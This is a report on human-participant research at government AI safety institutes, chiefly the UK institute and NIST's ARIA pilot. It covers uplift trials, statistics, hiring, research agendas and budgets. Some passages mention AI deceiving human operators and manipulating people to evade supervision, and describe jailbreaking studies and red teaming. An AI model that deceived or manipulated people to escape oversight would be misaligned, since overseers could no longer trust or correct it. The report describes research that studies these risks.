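# Human-participant research in government AI safety institutes and AI safety funding, 2023 to 2026

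## What human-participant research is and how it entered AI safety testing

AI developers and governments test AI models mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, a model might score 80 per cent on a biology benchmark of 300 questions about laboratory method. A human-participant trial measures what people do with a model's answers. Researchers might recruit 200 novices, give half of them the model, ask everyone to carry out a laboratory procedure, and compare how many in each group succeed. A model can score well on a benchmark without helping novices succeed, because they may ask it the wrong question, misread its reply or spoil the sample.

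Such trials are human-participant research, which collects data from recruited people who act, answer questions or interact under a study protocol. Since 2023, government AI safety institutes, especially the United Kingdom's, have run or commissioned many such studies, covering dangerous laboratory and computer tasks, persuasion, and AI companionship and advice.

Companies pay annotators to grade a model's outputs and hire testers to provoke bad ones, but these people are not research participants, because the study is of the model. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the distinction by whether people are subjects of the evaluation, who question a model or respond to it. The paper's category of "human interaction evaluation" is slightly wider than human-participant research because it includes the analysis of stored chat logs, which requires no recruitment.

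### The parts of a trial

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) randomly assigns participants either to use the AI or to a comparison group without it, which usually has ordinary internet access. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled might choose the AI, and their success would look like the model's effect. Random assignment spreads such differences evenly across the groups, on average, so researchers can attribute a later gap in results to the AI. Uplift means how much better people do with AI than with a comparison resource, so it depends heavily on what the comparison group has. A model that helps a lot compared with having no resources may add little for people who already have a search engine.

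Suppose that 100 novices work with the internet alone and 20 of them finish the procedure. Another 100 have the internet and an AI model, and 30 of them finish. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but a trial with 200 other novices would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval accounts for this variation. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 such trials. Here it runs from roughly −2 to 22 points, so the result is consistent with the model having no effect or doubling a novice's chance of success. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 14 points.

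Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual standard of statistical significance allows a false alarm in 5 of 100 trials of a useless treatment. Under that standard, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect a difference between true success rates of 20 and 30 per cent little more than a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 290 people in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard for novel causal claims, 5 false alarms in 1,000, which raises the number to about 500. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence that there is none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state what an uplift study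 lacks the power to show.

A laboratory trial could record completion, speed, errors and a dozen quality scores. Even if the AI changed none of them, about one in twenty would pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance. A careful trial therefore names one main outcome in advance, called the primary endpoint, and treats the others as supporting evidence. Researchers can preregister the trial by depositing their hypotheses, endpoint and planned analysis in a dated record before they see the data, which lets outsiders check that they kept to the plan.

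Testing AI creates additional problems. Participants in the comparison group can use a chatbot at home, and search engines now show them AI-written answers anyway, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. This exposure makes the two groups more alike, so it tends to make the model look less helpful, and less dangerous, than it is. Companies also update their models during trials. Organisations define "uplift" differently, too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK institute tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant a change in performance from one model version to the next.

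*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a test run with volunteers, that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because no regulatory or design decision currently depends on a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends that they aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) instead calls for adequately powered, preregistered studies, and for partnerships between developers and AI safety institutes where possible. Description is surely the better guide to why a novice got stuck. But a developer that must decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs an estimate of how large the uplift is, and close observation of a handful of volunteers cannot provide one.

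### The call for social scientists in 2019

The case for experiments on people predates the institutes and began with a different concern. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) was about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. One common approach trains a model on human judgements about which answer or action is better, so the model also learns from the judges' faults. People lack expertise, cannot follow very long chains of reasoning, and answer differently when a question is reworded.

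Irving and Askell's main example was a training method called debate. Two AI agents argue for rival answers, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the training rewards the winning agent. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy, because an honest debater can point out lies the judge would have missed. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct bias and extend reasoning only if judges were above a certain level of ability, and would otherwise amplify their weaknesses, but nobody knew whether ordinary people were above that level.

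Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so the essay proposed using people as the two debaters and the judge. This turns the problem into a social science experiment that needs no machine learning. The experiment requires a question whose true answer is known to the experimenters but not to the judge, a plausible false answer, and debaters who know more than the judge.

In an early prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one true pixel from each. The honest player usually won. In an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging believed the liar after misunderstanding the question in a way the honest expert never noticed. In a later debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the truthful expert.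 Irving and Askell offered these only as anecdotes, but they show how much a debate's format can affect its outcome, which is a reason to involve people trained in experimental design.

The essay then lists questions about judges that such people might answer. These include how well people judge without training, whether training improves them, whether researchers can identify good judges, and whether a good judge of one subject is also good in another. Others are which questions people answer well, which styles of debate are easiest to judge, and whether groups do better than individuals. Irving and Askell looked for help from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, and from the related fields of neuroscience and law. They could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people to answer questions and judge debates, and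 many social scientists to organise the work. Their main worry was that the experiments could be falsely reassuring. Human debaters may simply be poor liars, in which case honest arguments would win in the laboratory but lose against a capable machine.

In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's notice of the essay, Irving and Askell added that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it. Experimenters now have less need for people to stand in for language models, as the essay had assumed they would, because the models argue fluently. The essay's questions about the judge remain more relevant, and UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, still draws on them.

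### The missing evaluations of 2023 and 2024

A second line of argument started from users. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, divided safety evaluation into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society as a whole. For example, a capability test can show that a model produces falsehoods, but researchers have to study readers to learn whether anyone believes them. That depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. The paper held that evaluating human interaction always requires human participants. Some researchers had suggested simulating the participants with AI, but Weidinger and colleagues judged those methods too immature to support decisions.

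They then collected the safety evaluations that existed up to October 2023 and found that few examined human interaction. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, did this more systematically, with more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. Of these, 95 tested for stereotyping and toxic output, but only a few, across all risks, studied harms that arise when people use a system. Rauh and colleagues attributed this partly to AI practitioners knowing and liking automated benchmarks. They wrote that human-computer interaction research and the social sciences already had suitable methods, and asked for resources for the researchers who know how to use them.

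This count covered English-language publications and included an evaluation only if someone had already applied it to a generative AI system. The second condition excluded decades of work in human factors, the study of how people perform when they operate or supervise technical systems and of how to design for their limits. Experiments on pilots and autopilots, for example, would not have qualified. The gap it found was real but limited to the testing of generative AI.

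Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 21 of the few studies that involved people. They drew 11 from the DeepMind collection and 10 from their own knowledge and suggestions, so the review was not exhaustive. In most of the studies, people saw model output or chatted freely with a model. Few studies examined a model helping someone with a task, such as planning a cyberattack, which is what uplift trials examine. Most tested a single model or a single type of task, and few chose participants to represent a particular population. The more recent studies tended to address marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what a search engine or another person already makes possible.

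The same paper answers four objections to work of this kind: that it costs too much, that nobody can replicate it, that online recruits do not represent users in general, and that it may be wrong to expose people to harmful output. Shared protocols and test platforms would lower the cost, and wider recruitment would help make samples more representative. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest addressing the ethical problem with training, debriefing and, in hard cases, existing usage data instead of new participants. Replication looks like the hardest problem to solve, because reporting standards borrowed from medicine can record exactly which model a trial used but cannot make that model available again once its developer has replaced it.

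The debate over how to evaluate AI continues. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) called for measures that apply to real-world performance, and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) urged the field to change its methods as recently as August 2026. Human-participant research had nevertheless grown by then. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reported that her team at the UK institute had studied nearly 100,000 participants. She ranked methods by complexity and cost, from automated tests of whether a model refuses a request up to RCTs, which she called the "gold standard" for measuring influence on behaviour and psychology. An automated test can detect a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but how well the argument works depends on who reads it, what they believed before, and how long the conversation lasts.

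### Who pays, and what to ask of them

The money comes from government institutes, from philanthropic funders and from funds that AI companies back. The government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Such institutes can employ researchers themselves, commission trials from outside, or award grants. Any of these funders may announce support for research on people and AI and mean quite different things by it, so it helps to put the same questions to each programme:

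1. Whose work does the money pay for, by discipline?
2. Does the research recruit people as participants?
3. Does it ask how AI harms or assists people, or how well people supervise AI?

Growth on the second question is the easiest to see, because papers report their participant numbers. This growth is weak evidence of who gets paid. A biology uplift trial needs hundreds of novices, a laboratory, safety staff, biologists and a statistician, but it can run without a behavioural scientist, meaning a researcher trained in psychology, cognitive science, behavioural economics or experimental social science. A funder that pays for such a trial is funding a threat-specific use of human participants, which measures one named danger and gives no wider support to the discipline that supplied the method. Some grants do the reverse, for example by paying a cognitive scientist to work on a theory of human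 error without recruiting participants.

Participant totals are also misleading because online experiments can add tens of thousands of people with hardly any change in the number of researchers employed. A single persuasion study accounts for 77,000 of the nearly 100,000 participants in Gausen's figure.

An increase in participants also does not necessarily mean more evidence about supervision. A persuasion experiment of any size measures how far a model moves people's opinions, not whether a person reviewing the model's computer code would notice a planted flaw. Oversight research, which studies how well people judge, supervise or correct AI systems, needs its own experiments, with answers that the experimenter can verify but the participant cannot easily see. Irving and Askell asked for this research in 2019, but the papers of 2023 and 2024 dealt mainly with effects on users.

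Some studies concern both harm to users and human oversight of models. Ibrahim and colleagues outline an experiment in which hiring managers assess candidates either alone or with advice from a language model, to test whether they rely on it too heavily. The stated concern is harm to the manager, such as lost autonomy or later regret. But a manager who decides whether to accept a model's advice is also supervising the model, so a fair count of grants would have to include the study in both categories.

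## How the UK institute hired behavioural scientists and what it assigned them

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that had begun hiring researchers that summer. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out three functions for it: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

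AI's effects on its users were part of this remit from the start. The department wanted evaluations of psychological impacts, manipulation, persuasion, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. It listed persuasion both with cybercrime and weapons, as something that could help malicious actors, and with psychological harm, as a danger to society. It listed the ability to deceive human operators under loss of control. One experiment on deception could therefore interest officials worried about fraud, the welfare of chatbot users or AI escaping supervision, and the institute has since given all three reasons for such work.

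The paper was less definite about method. For societal impacts, the department suggested using usage data and incident reports after a system was deployed. The institute added experiments with recruited participants to its plans a few months later, around the time a behavioural scientist first joined its leadership.

### The appointments of early 2024

The institute's chair announced two new research directors on 5 February in his progress report *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Geoffrey Irving, one of the two researchers who had called for social scientists in 2019, came from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team working on how to align very capable AI. Christopher Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the work on societal impacts. He had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. They joined Yarin Gal, an associate professor who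 was already a research director. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the institute had announced as a research director the previous October, stepped back, partly to focus on other projects.

Summerfield's appointment put a scientist of human behaviour in charge of one of the institute's main lines of work. Hogarth reported that the institute had hired 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, but he did not break down either figure by discipline. His main measure of progress in hiring was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, so behavioural research outside AI did not count towards it. The total rose from 150 years in November to 168 in January.

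Four days later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations and said Summerfield's staff would include researchers, engineers and "behavioural/social scientists". It listed "human uplift evaluations" among its four main techniques, along with automated question sets, probing by experts and tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The institute tied uplift to harmful tasks, so a study of whether AI helps nurses or teachers would not count as an uplift evaluation, even if its design were similar.

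The work the institute could show by then involved no such trials. It had worked with Trail of Bits, a security company, to judge whether AI helps a novice carry out a cyberattack. The company's experts divided an attack into tasks and scored language models on each one. The institute acknowledged that nobody had measured how novices did without a model. In another test, researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers and asked a model for career advice. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 per cent of the time if they were less affluent. This is good evidence of bias in the model, but the test involved no real teenagers.

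The institute wanted to base later tests on more realistic user behaviour. Its priorities included psychological impacts and "epistemic" impacts, meaning effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. It was also setting up ethical oversight and data protection for research with human participants. University psychology departments already have such procedures, but the institute had to build them before it could run experiments at any scale.

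### One researcher for two kinds of study

In the job advert *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research*, the AI Safety Institute described experiments on people as a core part of its research. The successful candidate would help to lead studies of how people use AI, how it affects them psychologically and how it increases what they can do. The advert is undated, but its use of the institute's old name places it before February 2025.

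The institute's psychological questions were broad. It asked whether talking to a model changes someone's mood or level of anxiety, and whether people are more likely to believe fake news or conspiracy theories afterwards. It was also "very interested" in potentially dangerous gains in human capability, and gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples. It was looking for one person to work on both areas, and did not specify in the advert how that person would divide the time.

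Candidates needed training in behavioural science and significant experience of leading experiments on people, for example from graduate study in the cognitive or social sciences. They also had to understand research ethics and know how to collect data through online platforms such as Prolific, which recruits paid participants. The institute wanted machine-learning experience as well, because the researcher would adjust and evaluate models and write analysis software. The post therefore mainly suited the few behavioural scientists who already worked with language models, and a clinical psychologist or ergonomist without a background in AI would have struggled to qualify.

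The institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. That September it published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, which is now the earliest post on its blog labelled "Human Influence".

### What the renaming removed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It also stated that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

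Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better described priorities the team had always had. He said bias and discrimination were matters for other parts of his department, which ran a separate programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

That account is hard to reconcile with the institute's record. Its founding remit in 2023 included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and the career-advice test was one of the first pieces of research it chose to publicise. The renaming removed a subject the institute had already worked on.

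Neither document excluded research on persuasion and on users' psychology, but neither gave it as a reason for the institute to exist. Less than three months later, the institute published an agenda with a separate section on this research.

### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* divides the institute's work on risks into six domains and adds several programmes on defences. Many of these involve human participants, but the participants' role varies considerably, and some plans are firmer than others.

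Human Influence is the only domain that relies mainly on experiments with people. The team mostly runs laboratory-style user studies, which the agenda groups by three weaknesses that AI might exploit. People may be open to deliberate persuasion, deception and manipulation. They may form parasocial relationships, one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot or a fictional character. They may not notice that a system is steering their thoughts or behaviour for commercial or political ends. The team also surveys public attitudes, and one survey of more than a thousand people found that most UK respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human.

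The team planned to study persuasion by systems that use more than text, the effects of prolonged contact with relationship-seeking chatbots, and whether people end up better or worse off after getting advice from AI on health, careers and personal relationships. The question about advice concerns people's wellbeing, which matters even when no criminal or hostile state is involved.

The domain's example study is more closely connected with security. In this game, one player, the detective, questions a second player to work out their gender, and the second player either tells the truth or lies. A person or a chatbot can play either role. The institute planned to use the game to measure how well AI can draw personal information out of people and which groups of people are easiest to deceive. It justified the study partly by the risk of losing control of AI, since a system that evades supervision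 might need to manipulate someone. The team also offered its expertise to other parts of the institute, for example on social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving away access or information.

The Cyber Misuse team had more than 80 automated evaluations by then, and used security experts to probe the limits of what models could do. It planned "behavioural studies", in effect uplift trials, to compare how well less skilled people complete cyber tasks with access to AI models and with the internet alone. The team also wanted human baselines, which are records of how people perform on the tasks set for models, to check that it had judged the tasks' difficulty correctly.

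The Criminal Misuse team, which ministers had announced in February, was at an earlier stage. In its existing test, the team asked various models questions about crimes such as embezzlement and used another model to grade whether each reply gave substantial help. The agenda also included plans for behavioural studies in this area, with long tasks and a comparison against people using internet search. The wording could mean that people using a model would be compared with people using a search engine, or that a model would do the task alone and experts would compare its answer with a person's. Only the first design would measure uplift.

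The agenda lists Dual-use Science, a domain covering scientific abilities that can serve both medicine and weapons, but the institute withheld the details. The agenda therefore gives little indication of how many people take part in the institute's biological research.

Societal Resilience was new in 2025. Its team proposed to track how businesses and individuals use AI, drawing on usage data, interviews, case studies and field observation. It also hoped to follow risks such as widespread overreliance on AI. An observer in an office can notice behaviour that researchers would not think to test, such as staff who stop checking a tool's output when they are busy. Without a comparison group, though, the observer cannot tell how much of the carelessness is due to the tool.

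Researchers in the remaining domain, Autonomous Systems, planned to test only models, often in simulated computer networks. They had borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries for tracing the causes of accidents, but their part of the agenda did not draw on those industries' human-factors research.

Safeguard Analysis, one of the programmes on defences, planned "human jailbreaking studies". Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. The studies would examine the people who attempt this as well as the model, to find out how their background, training and teamwork affect their success. The Alignment team named cognitive science as one of the fields it would use. The Control team, which studies how to contain models that may act against their operators, listed human review of AI work as a future interest. It wanted research on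 real human auditors instead of the language models that had stood in for them.

### The Human Influence adverts

Two adverts for research assistants give the best public view of how the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team recruits. *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence* closed on 8 September, almost certainly in 2025, and *Research Assistant* closed on 1 June 2026. Both offered six-month contracts to people at the start of a research career, such as recent master's graduates.

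The team described its subject in nearly the same words in each advert, as when, why and how AI influences attitudes and behaviour. It also listed the same topics: persuasion, manipulation, deception, advice-giving, sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user), emotional relationships with AI, the human-like qualities of chatbots, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants). By 2026 the team had added that it measures effects on users to find risks to "human agency and wellbeing". The earlier advert gave one example of finished work, a very large persuasion study. The later one added a study of how people follow personal advice from chatbots and another that tracked relationships with human-like AI over time.

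Both adverts required strong coding skills, advanced statistics and experience of planning and running experiments on people. The preferred backgrounds included psychology, cognitive science, human-computer interaction, machine learning, data science and computational social science, which studies social behaviour through large datasets. Neither advert's list included human factors.

The institute's earlier advert required applicants to have worked on model evaluations and other AI safety projects, but in the 2026 advert this experience was only desirable. The institute also relaxed its nationality rule, having previously accepted only applicants who met the Civil Service's standard conditions. Both changes made it easier for a psychologist from outside the AI safety field to apply, although applicants still had to be able to code and to know how developers train frontier models.

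The pay was £65,000 in the earlier advert and £65,000 to £75,000 in the later one. At the bottom of that range, £37,150 was basic salary and the rest was a "technical allowance", which the institute explained by the need for deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI architectures. The institute uses the same explanation in its adverts for engineers, so it isn't specific to this post. A junior researcher who runs experiments on people can therefore earn as much there as an engineer at the same level.

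The AI Security Institute also advertised for a *Research Engineer*, with a deadline of 21 June 2026, to join a team called Societal Impacts, the name of Summerfield's line of work in 2024. The team studied criminal use of AI, damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and social engineering. Its projects included studies in which people and AI systems talk and play a game together, much like the detective game in the agenda. Applicants had to know the programming language Python and have experience in data, machine learning or web development, but experience of designing experiments with people was optional.

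The institute did not explain how Societal Impacts and Human Influence were related. Societal Impacts could be an umbrella for several teams, a separate team with overlapping interests, or a new name for an existing group, so the two adverts are not reliable evidence of two behavioural teams. As the engineer's post shows, a programme of experiments on people also employs many who are not behavioural scientists, such as engineers to build the website on which participants talk to a chatbot.

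### What the blog and the budget can show

Publication counts are another measure of this work's importance. On 17 November 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog listed 97 posts, including five tagged Human Influence and 13 tagged Red Team, which covers attempts to break models and their safeguards.

| Tag on the blog, 17 November 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 35 |
| Red Team | 13 |
| Engineering | 6 |
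| Human Influence | 5 |
| Control | 4 |
| Safety Cases | 3 |
| Chem-Bio | 2 |
| Analysis | 1 |
| Model Transparency | 1 |
| No visible tag | 27 |
| Total | 97 |

Human Influence's share of the posts depends heavily on which posts are counted. Most posts under Organisation announce partnerships, grants or similar news, although a few report tests of models. Without the Organisation and untagged posts, Human Influence accounts for five of 35, or one in seven. That overstates its share of the institute's research, because the untagged posts include most of the cyber evaluations, which are a large part of that research.

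The five posts are also unevenly spaced, dating from September 2024, September 2025, December 2025, April 2026 and June 2026. An earlier copy of the AI Security Institute's tagged list, saved in April 2026, had only the first three. In the five months after the June post, the institute published 18 more posts, none of them on Human Influence. This is weak evidence that interest had faded, because a year separated the first two posts and large experiments take a long time to run and write up.

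A tag is also an imperfect sign of research on people. The April 2026 post reports that how a user phrases a question affects how sycophantic a model's reply is, which researchers can establish by testing only the model. The June post introduces a benchmark for whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. By contrast, a pilot study of how much AI helps people with ordinary office tasks is tagged Analysis. The blog also omits some major work because the institute publishes papers separately. Of the three studies that the team highlighted to applicants in 2026, only the one on persuasion is recognisable from the titles of the tagged posts. The institute still featured that study on its home page in October 2026, as one of three selected items.

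Staff numbers and spending for each team would be more informative than a count of posts, but the institute publishes only totals. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page in June 2026, it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. The page listed seven research areas as examples, including Human Influence. Answers to parliamentary questions do not appear to give a breakdown by team either, but procurement notices, departmental accounts and freedom-of-information requests might provide one.

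The existence of a team is weak evidence of its share of the money. Ten research assistants employed for a full year at £65,000 each would cost roughly £760,000 with the employer's pension contributions, little more than 1 per cent of £66 million. Even after adding senior staff and payments to participants, the institute could keep a productive Human Influence team and spend nearly all its money on other things.

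### A programme of its own or a service to security teams

Based on these records, the institute may have built a lasting behavioural research team that chooses its own questions, or it may mainly employ people who can run experiments when the security teams need to measure a threat.

The choice of topics supports the first reading, at least for Human Influence. A service for the cyber and weapons teams would have no obvious reason to study whether people benefit from a chatbot's career advice or become attached to it over several weeks. The team included these questions in the May 2025 agenda, after ministers had redefined the institute around security, and a year later it had finished studies of both advice and attachment. Summerfield was still a research director in June 2026, more than two years after his appointment. So the programme continued after the government changed and the institute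 changed its name and dropped bias as a subject.

The planned cyber and criminal studies fit the other reading, in which the threat determines the research question. People take part in these studies because the institute needs to know how much a novice or a criminal gains from AI. The early advert listed helping with this kind of work among a behavioural scientist's duties, and the Human Influence team later offered its knowledge of social engineering to colleagues. A team can run its own research and also support other teams, but the public record doesn't show how staff divide their time, so it is impossible to say which kind of work takes priority when the two compete.

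The team appears to have research questions of its own, but it is less certain to last. The two research assistant posts were for six months each. Short contracts are normal for residencies, and the team may also have permanent senior posts, but these contracts are not evidence that it does. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the institute's parent department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The move brings the institute closer to the centre of power, but it is unclear how it will affect research on advice or companionship. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned at the time that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. The team recruits people with both experimental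 training and machine-learning skills, who would be hard to replace.

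## Human testing in the United States, the European Union and other governments

The UK institute belongs to an international network of ten public bodies that evaluate AI. The others represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Few of them have published research on people. The best-documented programme outside the UK came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the parent body of the US institute and develops measurement methods and technical standards for the Commerce Department.

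### How ARIA works

In May 2024, NIST published the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* for its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The plan proposes testing each AI application at three levels. In model testing, an engineer sends the application a fixed script of prompts to check that it can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it roughly as they would at home and then fill in a questionnaire. Because the task is the same at all three levels, NIST can check whether a fault found in the scripted test also affects real users.

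NIST set up the programme as research on people as well as software. According to the programme's design document, NIST's Research Protections Office had to approve any test with users before anyone enrolled. The team named in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* included specialists in human-computer interaction, user trust, psychology and neuroscience, and one in psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and attitudes. The team was small but covered a wider range of disciplines than the UK institute's adverts for research assistants.

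Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application was a chatbot for at least one of three everyday tasks, which NIST chose as harmless substitutes for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers.** The chatbot should discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
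- **Meal Planner.** The chatbot should respect the user's diet and preferences. The task stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder.** The chatbot should help to plan a trip without inventing places or routes. The task stood in for cases where a model confidently states something false.

The test materials that NIST (2025) published with the pilot's results show how the levels differed. In the TV Spoilers script, the chatbot was told that the user had watched *Friends* only as far as a certain episode, then asked about the characters' love interests. Red teamers could win either by extracting a spoiler or by getting the chatbot to withhold harmless information, so an application that refused everything would also fail. Field testers began with a conversation on any topic. They then did each task for as long as they liked and rated the answers for helpfulness,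 accuracy and completeness. They also reported whether they trusted the application, felt able to rely on it, and would cook the meal or take the trip.

ARIA measured trust and reliance, both standard subjects in human-factors research, only by asking testers, who may say they would cook a recommended meal and then never do so. The pilot also had no comparison group of people who planned a trip without AI, so it could describe users' experience of an application but not measure uplift.

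### Who took part in the pilot

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the pilot's online red teaming. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran this part with NIST in September and October 2024, and any adult living in the United States could join. Testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers then attacked office software from four companies in an in-person exercise at a security conference that October.

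Enrolment overstates the amount of usable data. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a NIST paper on how to score the results, draws on questionnaire answers from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Some people who enrolled may never have finished a session. The paper may also cover only part of the pilot, since it analyses 196 conversations and NIST's annotators examined 508. Even so, 19 is a very small sample of ordinary users. If four of 19 people reported a problem, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be below 10 per cent or above 40 per cent.

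The red teamers are also a borderline case of human-participant research. Their main job was to expose faults in the applications, so they were more like hired testers than subjects. But NIST also asked them about themselves, including how much effort an attack took, whether they had a strategy and whether they had to change it. The field testers fit the definition more clearly.

### What the pilot found

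Seven annotators read the conversations and made 1,582 sets of judgements about them. They recorded 185 cases in which the application had broken its rules and 445 in which it had not. They could not decide in another 111 cases, and they gave no verdict in the remaining 223 because of an earlier answer. NIST also published a smaller, calibrated set of judgements, with 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Some of these conversations were deliberate attacks, so neither set measures the failure rate for ordinary users. The 111 undecided cases suggest that trained readers with time to study a transcript often cannot tell whether a chatbot has broken a simple rule.

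NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' questionnaires in a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. The calculation works upwards from individual answers. It summarises the answers to each question, then combines the questions into one score for annotators and one for users, and averages those two to score each level of testing. The overall score is the worst of the three levels, so good results in one kind of test cannot hide bad results in another. NIST published three examples:

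| Level of testing | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The scores are more useful for comparisons within a column than across columns. They do not rank the applications, because each one did a different task and the scores have no margin of error. The meal planner did badly on the script, yet its field testers were fairly content, and their own ratings came to only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also warn that the high scores come from small samples. The pilot cannot show which explanation is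 right. The first would mean that user satisfaction is poor evidence of safety, and the third would mean that the scripted test is poor evidence.

The TV chatbot showed the reverse pattern, as field testers were less satisfied than the scripted test would suggest. Yet their answers to the question about spoilers gave a risk score of 0, while annotators who read the field-test conversations scored rule-breaking at 3.26. NIST had invited testers to ask about series they had never seen, so some may not have recognised spoilers. With so few testers this is only weak evidence, but people who supervise AI have the same difficulty whenever they lack the knowledge to judge its answers.

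### The US institute's remit, and whether ARIA continues

NIST also houses the US counterpart of the UK institute, originally called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the U.S. Department of Commerce directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is probably why the name changed.

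The institute's direction did not change with its name. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include making voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating capabilities that threaten national security, and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. The institute is also meant to look for hidden flaws and "malign foreign influence" in foreign systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The page lists no experiments on people and no work on users' wellbeing or their reliance on AI.

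The institute may still run human trials, since an evaluation of biological risk could include one. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, so the public record might not show who took part. Elsewhere in the government, Los Alamos National Laboratory has piloted a laboratory uplift study with volunteers.

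On 24 November 2026 the institute asked for public comment on a draft document about methods for evaluating uplift, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance could shape how companies and contractors run their trials, but it does not require anyone to run one.

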